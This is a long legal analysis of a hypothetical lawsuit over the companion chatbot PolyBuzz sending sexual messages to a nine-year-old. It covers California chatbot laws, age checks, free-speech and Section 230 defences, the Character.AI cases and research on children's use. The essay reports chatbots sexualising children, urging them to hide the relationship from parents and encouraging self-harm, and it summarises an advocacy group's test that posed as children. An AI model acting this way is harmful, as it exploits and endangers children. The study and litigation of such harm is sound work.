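Suppose that the girl used the chatbot on five days, that it sent her 300 sexual messages, that Cloud Whale broke three of its duties, and that a jury values her actual damages at $50,000. These numbers are invented.

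| Method of counting | Violations | Total at $1,000 each | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the child | 1 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| One for each duty | 3 | $3,000 | $50,000 |
| One for each duty on each day | 15 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| One for each sexual message | 300 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

In this example, the minimum makes a difference only if the court counts more than 50 violations. Counting each message as a violation would be hard to defend, because the law requires a company to "institute reasonable measures", and a company that has none has arguably failed once, however many messages follow. The California Supreme Court took a similar approach to civil penalties in a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen, counting one violation for each person they misled rather than one for each false statement.

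The minimum would help Connelly more if a jury accepted that her daughter was hurt but could not put a dollar amount on the harm. Even then, the right to legal fees might be worth more to her than the minimum.

### Whether the law covers written role-play

When a chatbot's user is a known minor, SB 243 requires reasonable measures to stop it from producing "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" or "directly stating that the minor should ...". The published accounts describe a character that wrote about sexual acts with the girl, and none mentions an image.

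Few people would call a written message visual material, even though it is visible on a screen. If "visual" covered text, it would exclude almost nothing except speech. SB 243 also takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from a federal law about the sexual exploitation of children, which courts mostly apply to photographs and videos. That definition covers real and simulated sexual acts but probably not kissing or undressing.

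Connelly has a better chance with direct statements. In this kind of role-play the user takes part in the story, so a character that tells her what to do next is arguably telling the child to do it. Cloud Whale would answer that describing an imaginary act is different from urging someone to perform a real one, and that lawmakers included the word "directly" for that reason. The full logs could settle this, because a single message urging the girl to do something to herself would fit the wording far better than days of narration.

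Another bill makes Cloud Whale's reading more plausible. In 2025 lawmakers also passed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of "engaging in sexually explicit interactions", among other things. Those words would plainly have covered written role-play. Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but vetoed it because he feared it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. A judge could conclude that lawmakers knew how to cover sexual conversation and did not do so in SB 243.

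Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, tried to strengthen it three months after Newsom signed it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that his new bill would have required operators to prevent the forbidden content, rather than only take reasonable measures against it. The bill would also have covered "facilitating the exchange" of sexual material, and the committee's summary of the new duty no longer includes the word "visual". One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said the bill would protect minors from sexually explicit material "of any kind".

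This is useful but weak evidence of a gap. The committee did not discuss written role-play or explain why the word was dropped, and it loosely described SB 243 as a law about "sexually explicit material". A coalition of industry groups told the committee there were "no clear gaps" to fill. California courts also give little weight to lawmakers' later views of an earlier law.

Adam's Law addresses the problem much more directly. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that allow children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from engaging in obscene matter with a child or "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". Obscene matter includes writing under California's Penal Code. A character that posed as a romantically interested classmate would break the rule on romantic interest before it sent any sexual message.

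Cloud Whale has the better argument under the wording of SB 243 if the logs contain only narrated role-play. That would also slightly weaken Connelly's negligence claim, because she could not use this duty to create a presumption of negligence. She could still argue that a careful company would have prevented the conversations, because SB 243 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place.

### What counts as knowing that a user is a minor

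The three duties towards minors in SB 243 apply to "a user that the operator knows is a minor". The operator must actually know that the particular user is a minor, whereas many laws also cover a company that should have known. Evidence that Cloud Whale expected teenage users would therefore help Connelly's negligence claim much more than the SB 243 claim.

If the girl entered her real birth date when she signed up, Cloud Whale had her age on file and would struggle to deny knowing it. Its knowledge would be much harder to prove if she entered an adult's birth date, or none, and the company's only clue was what she allegedly told the character.

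A company ordinarily knows what its employees know, and probably no employee read the message at the time. Likewise, under the Federal Trade Commission's guidance on children's privacy, a chat room operator may not have actual knowledge of a child's age if she announces it in the chat but nobody at the company is aware of the message.

Connelly can reply that a chat room only carries messages between people, whereas PolyBuzz's software processed her daughter's message to answer it. The argument would be stronger if the character's reply mentioned the girl's age or the software saved her age for later conversations, because Cloud Whale would then have had that information in its own records and used it. If a safety filter had flagged the message, the company could hardly deny knowledge just because nobody had looked at the alert. No California appeals court has decided whether a company counts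 as knowing something under SB 243 when only its software has processed the information.

Cloud Whale's argument about pretence in role-play applies here too, because even an employee who read the message might only have suspected the girl's real age. If she plainly stated her age outside the story, a judge should at least let a jury decide, but if she only mentioned homework or a teacher, the claim will probably fail.

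Connelly could also argue that Cloud Whale chose not to find out the child's age. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge if a defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Not asking users' ages looks suspicious, but it is not quite the same as taking steps to avoid learning them. Much better evidence would be internal messages showing that Cloud Whale had removed an age question because too many children were answering it honestly.

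SB 300 would have replaced "knows" with "actual knowledge". The committee presented this as an expansion, although "actual knowledge" usually means the same thing or something narrower. The likely explanation is another California law, AB 1043, under which an app developer that receives a signal about a user's age has actual knowledge of that age, even if the developer ignores the signal. The new wording would have connected the two laws. But AB 1043 does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it cannot establish that the companies knew the child's age in Connelly's case.

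### Whether an app store can be an operator

Google may have known the girl's age even if Cloud Whale did not. If Google had her age on a supervised account and counts as an operator, Connelly could bring the chatbot claim against Google, which can pay damages more easily than Cloud Whale.

SB 243's definition is broad enough that one could argue it covers Google. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that the law affects anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users, not just its developers. Google Play made PolyBuzz available to the girl in the everyday sense of the words.

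The duties fit an app store badly, though. An operator must control what "its companion chatbot" produces, remind users to take breaks and publish its suicide protocol. Google cannot do this for another company's app. If a store were an operator, a web browser or a phone maker might be one too. AB 1043 also refers separately to developers and a "covered application store", which suggests that lawmakers name app stores when they mean to regulate them.

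The suitability warning is Connelly's best example of a duty that Google could easily perform, by adding a sentence to the app's page. But a judge is unlikely to treat Google as an operator for that duty and not for the others. Google would also invoke Section 230, because the claim would concern its role in offering another company's app. The broader definition is more likely to cover a business that puts another company's chatbot in its own branded service.

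The Chromebook case will probably not settle this question, because Google runs the AI there itself. It could still lead to an early ruling on what an operator has to know about a user's age. The family in that case must also show that a general assistant counts as a companion chatbot. Eichen and Leong think the definition probably covers some general assistants, because it depends on what a system can do, not on how a company markets it.

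### A repeal that takes effect during the case

Adam's Law does not apply to the girl's conversations, but it may still damage Connelly's claim. On 1 January 2027 it removes all three of SB 243's duties towards known minors. The stricter duties that replace them do not begin until 1 July, so for six months neither chatbot law will have a rule in effect about sexual content for minors.

California courts have long held, and the state Supreme Court restated in 1977, that a right created only by statute ends when lawmakers repeal the statute without preserving pending claims, unless a court has already entered a final judgment. Adam's Law has no clause that expressly preserves claims under the deleted duties, and Connelly cannot obtain a final judgment within a month of suing. Cloud Whale could therefore ask the judge to dismiss the part of her claim that rests on those duties.

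Her best answer is that lawmakers were replacing weak protections with stronger ones. Courts treat an old law as continuing if lawmakers repeal it and re-enact substantially the same rule. The new duties have the same purpose, and nothing suggests that lawmakers wanted to forgive past violations. But the six-month gap and the different remedies make the two sets of rules less alike. SB 243 still contains the suitability warning, the duty to reveal that a chatbot is not human, and the right to sue for breaches of either, so Connelly would not lose the whole claim.

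Adam's Law will leave families worse off in some respects. A child can recover actual damages, but the law drops the $1,000 minimum and requires emotional harm to amount to "serious emotional distress". Families can sue only over certain duties, which apply to an operator that permits children to use its chatbot, and they cannot sue over a failure to check ages. A company that officially bans minors but lets them in could argue that only public prosecutors can act against it. Prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

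### Age checks by the app or the device

SB 243's protections for minors apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, and the law does not require operators to ask users' ages, so an operator may reduce its legal risk by not asking. Adam's Law removes that incentive by requiring operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Many other states' chatbot laws still apply only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, according to Eichen and Leong, but Colorado's 2026 law also requires operators to estimate ages.

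An app can monitor what a user does and ask her age again if she says something that contradicts it, but a child can type any birth date when first asked. In May 2026, California's attorney general proposed rules under an earlier social media law that would not accept a self-declared age or an age restriction in the terms of service as a sufficient check. The rules would accept an age estimate based on a user's face, an identity document, or a cryptographic method that confirms whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. Chatbot operators will have to meet this standard where they have no age signal from a device, as on a website. PolyBuzz's reported practice of asking for a birth date in its phone app and nothing on its website would not meet it.

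AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, instead requires the device's operating system to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account. When an app is first downloaded and opened, its developer must request a signal that puts the user into one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The developer does not receive a name or a birth date. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the developer is then treated as knowing the user's age group on every version of the service, so it could not ignore the signal when the same user moved to its website.

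If the girl had used her own device with her real age on it, Cloud Whale would have learned from this system that she was under 13. On a parent's phone, the system would probably have identified her as an adult. AB 1043 could correct some of these mistakes, because a developer that has its own "clear and convincing" information that the signal is wrong must rely on that information. A child's plain statement of her age in a chat might qualify. Families cannot sue under AB 1043, and the law does not require anyone to verify the age a parent enters or to stop a child from downloading an adult app.

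### App stores, parents and the courts

Other states have made app stores more responsible for checking users' ages. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana soon followed. The Texas law requires stores to verify every user's age, link a minor's account to a parent's, and obtain the parent's consent for each download or purchase. Such a rule would have covered a free app like PolyBuzz, so it might have stopped the girl's download if she had used her own account, but it would not have stopped a child using a parent's account.

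In December 2025, days before the Texas law was due to take effect, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it because it probably violated free speech. He compared it to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a child could come in or buy a book. Texas appealed the preliminary order.

The objection is strong against a law that covers every app, because most apps contain nothing unsuitable for children, but it is weaker against an age check for a sexual chatbot. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld another Texas law, which makes pornographic websites verify users' ages, reasoning that the burden on adults was incidental to keeping sexual material from children. The decision may not cover all of PolyBuzz, which also offers fantasy and horror characters, but a company could limit the check to sexual role-play.

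California's more demanding laws have already met opposition. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto a social media law he signed on the same day as Adam's Law, arguing that it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". Google sued to block that law in November, and Meta and TikTok sued too, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026). Adam's Law had wider support, including from OpenAI. *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the lawyer Kandi Parsons, who explains that companies generally prefer all their competitors to face the same requirements. She also expects free-speech challenges under the First Amendment if states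 pass stricter AI laws.

Privacy is the more practical objection. Checking identity documents creates records that thieves can steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photographs, held mainly because of disputes over age. People have more reason to fear such a leak if the records link them to a sexual app. AB 1043's age groups reveal much less, but they are only as accurate as the information entered during set-up. Estimating age from a face falls between these two methods. The software often mistakes 17-year-olds for adults but should rarely mistake a nine-year-old for one, though a child could hold up an older sibling's photograph.

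The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) records the American Innovators Network's complaint that the bill would burden startups disproportionately. An age signal from the device addresses much of this complaint, because a small developer can use it without building its own age-checking system.

Leaving the whole task to parents would avoid most of these objections, but it would fail whenever a parent misunderstood a setting or lent a child a phone. Parents usually know a child's age better than any software can estimate it, so it makes sense for them to enter it once on the device and for app stores and apps to act on it. An app would still have to respond when a conversation suggested that the age was wrong, since only the app has access to the conversation.

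Cloud Whale may argue that it can't have been careless to operate without an effective age check before California required one. That argument would matter more under SB 243, which did not require an age check, than in the negligence claim, where a jury can find that a company should have taken an affordable precaution before any law required it.

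## Whether a chatbot's words are a defective product or protected speech

Even if Cloud Whale knew the girl's age, it could still invoke the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution. It would argue that Connelly is suing over words, and that courts rarely award damages for the effect of words on a reader. Connelly would answer that the words came from a machine Cloud Whale had designed badly.

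### The argument that the output shows a defect

A large language model, rather than an employee, writes a chatbot's replies. The model is software that has learned statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text, and it composes each reply from the conversation so far, the character's description and the company's instructions. The company chooses the text the model learns from, the behaviour it rewards in later training and the filters that check a reply before the user sees it. A sexual message to a nine-year-old is therefore evidence about those choices, much as a failed brake is evidence about the design of a car.

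The strongest point in this argument is that a chatbot's words have no human author. A court that punishes a novelist punishes someone for expressing an idea, but a chatbot company usually says it never wanted its software to send the message. The company can also fix the fault without suppressing any idea, by blocking sexual replies to children and leaving adults' conversations alone. Unlike a book, a chatbot also responds to one particular child. Garcia (2025), a mother whose lawsuit produced the main ruling on this question, complained to the US Senate about a chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

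### The argument that the output is speech

Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, argued the opposite in that lawsuit. AEI, a think tank, quotes its argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims over allegedly harmful speech, even where a child died. In 1981, for example, California's Court of Appeal rejected such a claim by a girl who was nine when other children attacked her, allegedly copying a scene in a television film. In 1988 it rejected another by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records.

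On this view it does not matter that no human wrote the reply, because the First Amendment also protects people who want to read or hear it. A user who writes a fantasy story with a chatbot gets plot, dialogue and ideas from it, as a novel's reader does. For similar reasons, the US Supreme Court held in 2011 that the First Amendment protects video games, even though players help decide what happens in them. It struck down a California law against selling violent games to children, and a company could fairly ask why a jury should be able to use damages to impose a restriction that lawmakers could not enact.

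Liability could also affect many conversations besides the ones that caused harm. Juries decide afterward what was reasonable, so a developer can't know which of its millions of daily conversations will lead to a lawsuit. The cautious response is to block anything risky, which could include sex education, dark fiction, or a frank talk with someone considering suicide. AEI also argues that treating chatbot output as something other than speech would deter companies from developing these tools.

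Cloud Whale would have more trouble with the free-speech argument than Character Technologies did, because sexual material for children is an established exception to First Amendment protection. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld a shopkeeper's conviction for selling a 16-year-old magazines that were legal for adults, so a nine-year-old does not have the same right as an adult to read sexual role-play. Cloud Whale could argue that it cannot protect children without restricting adults, but that would be a weak argument if the girl had told the chatbot her age. But the exception covers only material that is obscene by the standard for minors, so Connelly would have to use the logs to show that the messages went beyond flirtation.

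Connelly can also cite a 1975 case in which a Los Angeles radio station's contest led listeners to race, causing a fatal crash. The station invoked the First Amendment, and the California Supreme Court answered that the Constitution does not excuse physical injury merely because words caused it. In the Osbourne case, the Court of Appeal distinguished that decision because the station had urged its listeners to act in real time, whereas a record is made long before anyone hears it. A character that tells a child what to do next is closer to the radio station. But the 1975 case involved a death, and she alleges only emotional harm.

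### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III. According to her complaint, he began using Character.AI at 14, when it was rated suitable for 12-year-olds. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic and sexual. Within months he became withdrawn and left his school's basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. He died in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

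The companies and the founders asked Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. She refused to dismiss most of it in her May *Order* (2025). Like a California judge ruling on a demurrer, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller who had challenged a law on behalf of the young men it was not allowed to serve. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she thought it had only listed comparisons, such as video games and social media, without explaining how the output was similar to them.

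Conway took a distinction from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in a 2024 case about social media. A company that programs an algorithm to remove posts with a certain message is making its own decision about expression, but if it leaves that decision to an AI system, there may be no human decision to protect. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second situation and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that its output was speech "at this stage". Her ruling was narrower than Courthouse News suggested when it reported that she had said language models are not speech. Character Technologies could have argued again that the output was speech once both sides had gathered evidence.

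Critics thought even this went too far. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory". Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. He is probably right that the words are speech, but that does not settle the case, because courts punish threats and fraud, which also consist of words. A judge could accept that the chatbot's messages are speech and still ask whether the Constitution protects sexual messages to a child.

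For product liability, Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia complained of defects in the app, but not where she complained of ideas or expressions. The alleged defects included the failure to confirm users' ages, characters programmed with human mannerisms, and the lack of any way for users to exclude indecent content. Conway relied partly on a Florida ruling that the ride-hailing company Lyft's app was a product when it allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. The sexual conversations did not turn Garcia's claim into one about ideas or expressions, because in Conway's view they had been possible only through the design defects.

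Goldman considers this distinction illusory, since nobody can describe what is wrong with an app without describing what it does. That is a serious objection to some of Garcia's complaints. A character that stutters and insists it is human, for example, is both a design choice and fiction. The objection is much weaker for a missing age check, because an age check works the same way whatever the characters say. Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking one, because the First Amendment prevents governments from requiring age checks online. He wrote that before the Supreme Court upheld such a requirement for pornographic websites in June 2025.

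Connelly's allegations would divide in a similar way. The missing age check and warning are faults in the app itself, and so, probably, is its failure to react when the girl indicated that she was under 13. The classmate character is harder to classify because another user may have written its description as fiction. If Connelly sued over the sexual messages alone, without attributing them to a design fault, Conway's reasoning would not help her.

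A Los Angeles judge need not follow a Florida trial court, and judges in California have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. Conway cited a 2023 decision in which a California state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, and another from that year in which a federal judge in California compared some features of several social media platforms to physical goods. In the Los Angeles social media cases, Judge Kuhl dismissed the strict product liability claims but kept the negligence claims. Connelly's negligence claim is therefore safer than the strict liability claim, and Conway's order also supports it. She held that the defendants had a duty of care because, by releasing Character.AI, they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

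Garcia also argued that written role-play violated a Florida law against simulating sexual activity live online for a child under 16. In the same order, Conway let that claim continue because neither side had properly explained whether text could count as simulation. Cloud Whale would similarly argue that text falls outside SB 243's duty on sexual content, which refers to "visual material".

### Google's part in *Garcia* and the settlement

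Shazeer and De Freitas, the founders of Character Technologies, had developed chatbots at Google, which declined to release them for safety reasons. The two men left in 2021. Google later supplied their company with cloud computing and, in August 2024, rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence for the company's model. Google told Conway that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI.

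Conway allowed two theories against Google. The first was that Google had made a component of the product, because the underlying model was allegedly built at Google and could not have run without its chips. The second was that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. The second theory requires actual knowledge, and Garcia pointed to warnings by Google's own researchers that people would read too much into a chatbot's words. It also requires substantial help, and routine business services do not qualify. Conway thought Google's services went beyond routine because Google had tailored them to one customer.

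Connelly would struggle to use either theory. Nobody has reported that Google built or supplied PolyBuzz's model, and any developer that meets Google's terms can buy advertisements on YouTube or list an app on Google Play. Advertising and app listings look like the routine services that Conway distinguished. Conway also did not decide in her order whether offering an app on Google Play makes Google liable for that app.

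Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over several injured children, including two teenagers who had died by suicide, Law360 reported from federal court filings. The report did not give the terms. With the settlement, no jury decided whether Character.AI had caused Sewell's death or what Google had known, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning on speech.

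### The Texas girl who started at nine

The lawsuit most like Connelly's began in Texas in December 2024 and concerned two children. One was an 11-year-old girl who, according to Futurism, was nine and in third grade when an older pupil introduced her to Character.AI. Her mother alleged that the chatbot exposed the girl to "hypersexualized" conversations, causing her to develop sexualised behaviour too early, without her mother's knowledge. The other child, a 17-year-old boy, had allegedly harmed himself after talking to the characters. Tech Justice Law, one of the two groups that represented the families, says on its page *A.F., on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies* that chatbots had instructed and encouraged him to do so.

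The families' *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) is much like Connelly's, as reporters have described it. Both families said that the children had told the chatbots they were minors, and that Character Technologies had no effective barrier to children's use. They claimed strict liability for the design and the lack of warnings, as well as negligence, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Their claim against Character Technologies under COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, was probably their weakest because families have no right to sue under it.

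The lawyers attributed the sexual content to training. They argued that a model trained on text that includes sexual material and abusive conversations will reproduce both unless the company adds safeguards, and that such safeguards were feasible and cheap. This explanation could help Connelly too, but she would need an expert with access to PolyBuzz's model and training data. Cloud Whale may not have trained the model itself, in which case some of that evidence belongs to another company.

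The Texas families asked for money and for an order taking Character.AI offline until the company had fixed its defects. The free-speech objection is strongest against that kind of order, because it would stop millions of adults from using a service that had not harmed them. Connelly, by contrast, reportedly seeks damages for one child, which would leave Cloud Whale free to decide how to change its app.

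The families accused Google of being "effectively a co-creator" of Character.AI. They alleged that Google had contributed money, staff and technology, and had agreed that the founders should develop the chatbot outside the company to avoid its safety rules. They alleged the agreement "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but cannot yet prove it. Google spokesman José Castañeda told Michigan Public (2024) that user safety was a top concern and that Google took a "cautious and responsible approach" to releasing AI products.

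The Texas families said Google had backed the chatbot's developer, whereas Connelly says Google advertised the finished app to her daughter and delivered it. She does not need to prove a secret agreement, and Google's own records should show most of what happened. But unlike the Texas families, she can blame Google only for putting a child in contact with the chatbot, not for how the chatbot behaved. The cases overlap somewhat, because the Texas complaint also mentioned Google's app store, where Character.AI had an "Editor's Choice" badge. A similar endorsement of PolyBuzz would be valuable evidence for Connelly, but none has been reported.

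Before Google and Character Technologies settled the Texas case along with the others, the boy's mother told a US Senate hearing that Character Technologies had forced her into arbitration. She said it relied on terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that limited its liability to $100. Cloud Whale will probably try something similar against Connelly if its terms allow it.

A Virginia family brought a similar case in December 2025. The family alleges that Character Technologies marketed its service as safe for minors while the chatbot encouraged an 11-year-old to have sexual conversations (Mealey's, *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child*, 2025). Unlike Character Technologies, Cloud Whale could answer the marketing allegation by pointing to its ban on under-18s, but its "tailored for young users" guide would weaken that answer.

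### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Conway did not rule on Section 230, which protects a service only from liability for information that someone else provided. The Texas lawyers had prepared for that defence by stating in their complaint that Character Technologies itself provided the chatbot's messages and that no third party's content had harmed the children.

The wording of Section 230 favours the plaintiffs. It defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, and a company whose software composes a new sentence is at least partly responsible for it. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing in a case against Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and so falls outside the protection. His remark has no legal force, but the two politicians who wrote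 Section 230 have also said that it does not cover such output.

A company could reply that its model only recombines other people's text in response to what the user typed. In 2016 a federal appeals court protected Google after its software automatically joined extracts from web pages into a misleading search result that seemed to link a man to a child sex offence. But every phrase in that result came from an existing page, whereas a companion chatbot's replies mostly do not.

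Blaming a user who wrote the classmate character would probably not help Cloud Whale much. Garcia alleged that custom characters on Character.AI depended mainly on the company's programming and training data, and only partly on the user who created them. If PolyBuzz works the same way, Section 230 might at most protect Cloud Whale from a claim that it should have rejected the character's description.

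The two federal defences also conflict. To get the full benefit of the First Amendment, a company would say that the chatbot's words are its own expression, but Section 230 protects the company only if they are someone else's. Character Technologies avoided saying who was speaking by stressing its users' right to listen. Goldman thinks this choice also helps the company because it could still deny being the publisher if someone sued it for something like defamation.

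A company can also win a chatbot case without either defence, as OpenAI did in May 2025, when a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law to an accusation ChatGPT had invented against a radio host. The most useful 2026 decision for Connelly on AI and Section 230 may be the March ruling on Meta's tools for advertisers, because the judge treated AI help with an advertisement as Meta's own contribution. A chatbot contributes far more to a conversation than those tools did to an advertisement. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco and the family suing Google over a school Chromebook all complain about a company's own chatbot, so either court may have to decide whether the chatbot's output is a product, speech or other people's information. Of these cases, only a California appeals court's ruling in the OpenAI ones would bind Connelly's judge.

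### What a bankrupt developer can pay

A family can win the argument about speech and still collect little if the company is bankrupt. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) also mentions its legal troubles. The lawsuits may have hastened the failure, but the company had expected only $16.7 million in revenue in 2024, according to the Texas complaint.

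In December 2024, lawyers for families suing Character.AI alleged that Google's $2.7 billion deal with the company had taken its best staff, rewarded its investors, and left only enough money to wind it down. They estimated that Noam Shazeer, its co-founder, personally gained between $750 million and $1 billion.

Character.ai held an auction at the start of December 2026. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with some of the company's legal claims, for $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the Smirks and Pangs bid included $24.7 million in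 cash. Even if Disney paid entirely in cash, the two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company owed and must also cover the costs of the bankruptcy. A judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

Injured families are in a weak position when a company goes bankrupt. The filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against it. Lenders with security over its assets get paid first, and people with injury claims normally share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. If Character Technologies still owed money under the January settlements when it filed, those families are in the same position. Liability insurance can help, but policies have limits and exclusions.

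Character Technologies asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, the buyer can keep operating the same chatbot without owing the families anything for earlier injuries. Creditors can sometimes recover money that a company paid to its owners before it failed, but they generally have to show that the payment left it insolvent or was meant to cheat them.

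Cloud Whale, which sells subscriptions to PolyBuzz, is not known to be in financial trouble. If it went bankrupt, Connelly's case against it would pause, but her case against Google could normally continue because the pause protects only the bankrupt company. Google could certainly pay, as could a defendant in the Character.AI settlements, so keeping Google in the case is especially important for Connelly.

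A bankruptcy can also put evidence at risk. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale of Character.AI's data, which by their count included 2.1 million minors' accounts. The company has since said that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. That protects the children's privacy, but the announcement does not explain what will happen to the chat logs, which a family that has not yet sued may need. Connelly already has at least some of her daughter's logs, but her lawyers would be wise to demand early that Cloud Whale preserve the complete set and the version of the model that generated the replies.

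## What is known about the harm of sexual chatbot conversations to children

Connelly could lose even with complete chat logs if she can't prove that the conversations hurt her daughter. Researchers have studied how many children use companion chatbots. They have studied less thoroughly how often these chatbots turn sexual with a user who says she is a child, and they know far less about whether such conversations cause lasting harm.

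### How many children use companion chatbots

The best-known figure is that 72 percent of American teenagers have used AI companions. It comes from a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families and campaigns on children's safety. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the group's report, describes such use as "mainstream teen behavior."

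That figure depends heavily on the survey's wording. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which included general assistants such as ChatGPT. Anyone who had tried one once also counted. Michael Robb, the group's head of research, wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, Education Week (2025) reported. eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), a chart based on the same survey, gives a more useful figure in its title.

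A narrower definition produces a much lower number. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, conducted in February and March 2026 for eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The children picked the apps they had used from a list, and the researchers counted an app as a companion only if it was marketed mainly for friendship, emotional support or romance. Eight percent had ever used one, and 4 percent had used one in the previous four weeks. Some children may have hidden their use, since the researchers recruited them through their parents. But a Pew survey of American teenagers in autumn 2025 also suggests that only a minority use chatbots for personal purposes. McClain, Anderson and colleagues report that 16 percent had used them for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support.

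Data on children as young as Connelly's daughter are scarce. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 58 percent of those aged 9 to 12 had used AI chatbots, but it had no separate category for companion chatbots. Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch* reports that in May 2025, only 7 percent of American parents with a child aged 8 to 10 said the child used chatbots, as far as they knew. The different age groups and dates may explain part of the gap, but parents are probably also unaware of some use.

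In the Australian survey, only about 45 children aged 10 to 12 had used a companion, or 6 percent of that age group. Records of what children type could avoid the problem of faulty memories, but they also include few young children. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* analysed keystrokes from 3,363 young people whose parents had installed monitoring software. Only 47 were listed as nine years old, and the researchers suspected that some of the youngest users' ages were wrong.

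In the Australian survey, only 43 percent of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, so if Connelly did not know, she was in the same position as most such parents. The survey's list of companions included PolyBuzz. Herbert and colleagues checked the services' terms of use in March 2026 and classed six as restricted to adults. PolyBuzz was not among them, although Qustodio had reported that its terms banned under-18s. The terms may vary by country or have changed, so Connelly's lawyers should establish which version applied to her daughter.

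### How chatbots respond to a user who says she is a child

The most direct evidence comes from adults who pose as children. In 2025, researchers from two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI by posing as five invented children aged 12 to 15. For each child, they chose ten popular characters that might appeal to that child. They talked to every character for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five. They then had longer conversations, of 30 to 60 minutes, with the 26 characters that offered ideas and asked questions.

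ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) reports that researchers logged 669 harmful chatbot replies in about 50 hours. They classed 296 of them, about one every ten minutes, as grooming or sexual exploitation. Some of these replies described simulated sexual acts, and some told the child to hide the relationship from parents.

The figure of 296 includes flirting, excessive praise and cuddling as well as sexually explicit messages. The researchers counted every reply separately, so one long scene could add many to the total. The share of conversations that became sexual would be a better measure. The researchers also raised sensitive topics in some conversations, and one character they chose was labelled "your boyfriend". A child asking another character about homework would probably have received fewer such replies.

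Even so, the test is good evidence that Character.AI's protections failed repeatedly. The service had an under-18 age on each account and a stated age in each chat, but some characters still continued the conversation. The groups published full transcripts, so anyone can recount the replies using a stricter definition. But they did not run the same conversations from adult accounts, so it is unclear how much the stated age mattered.

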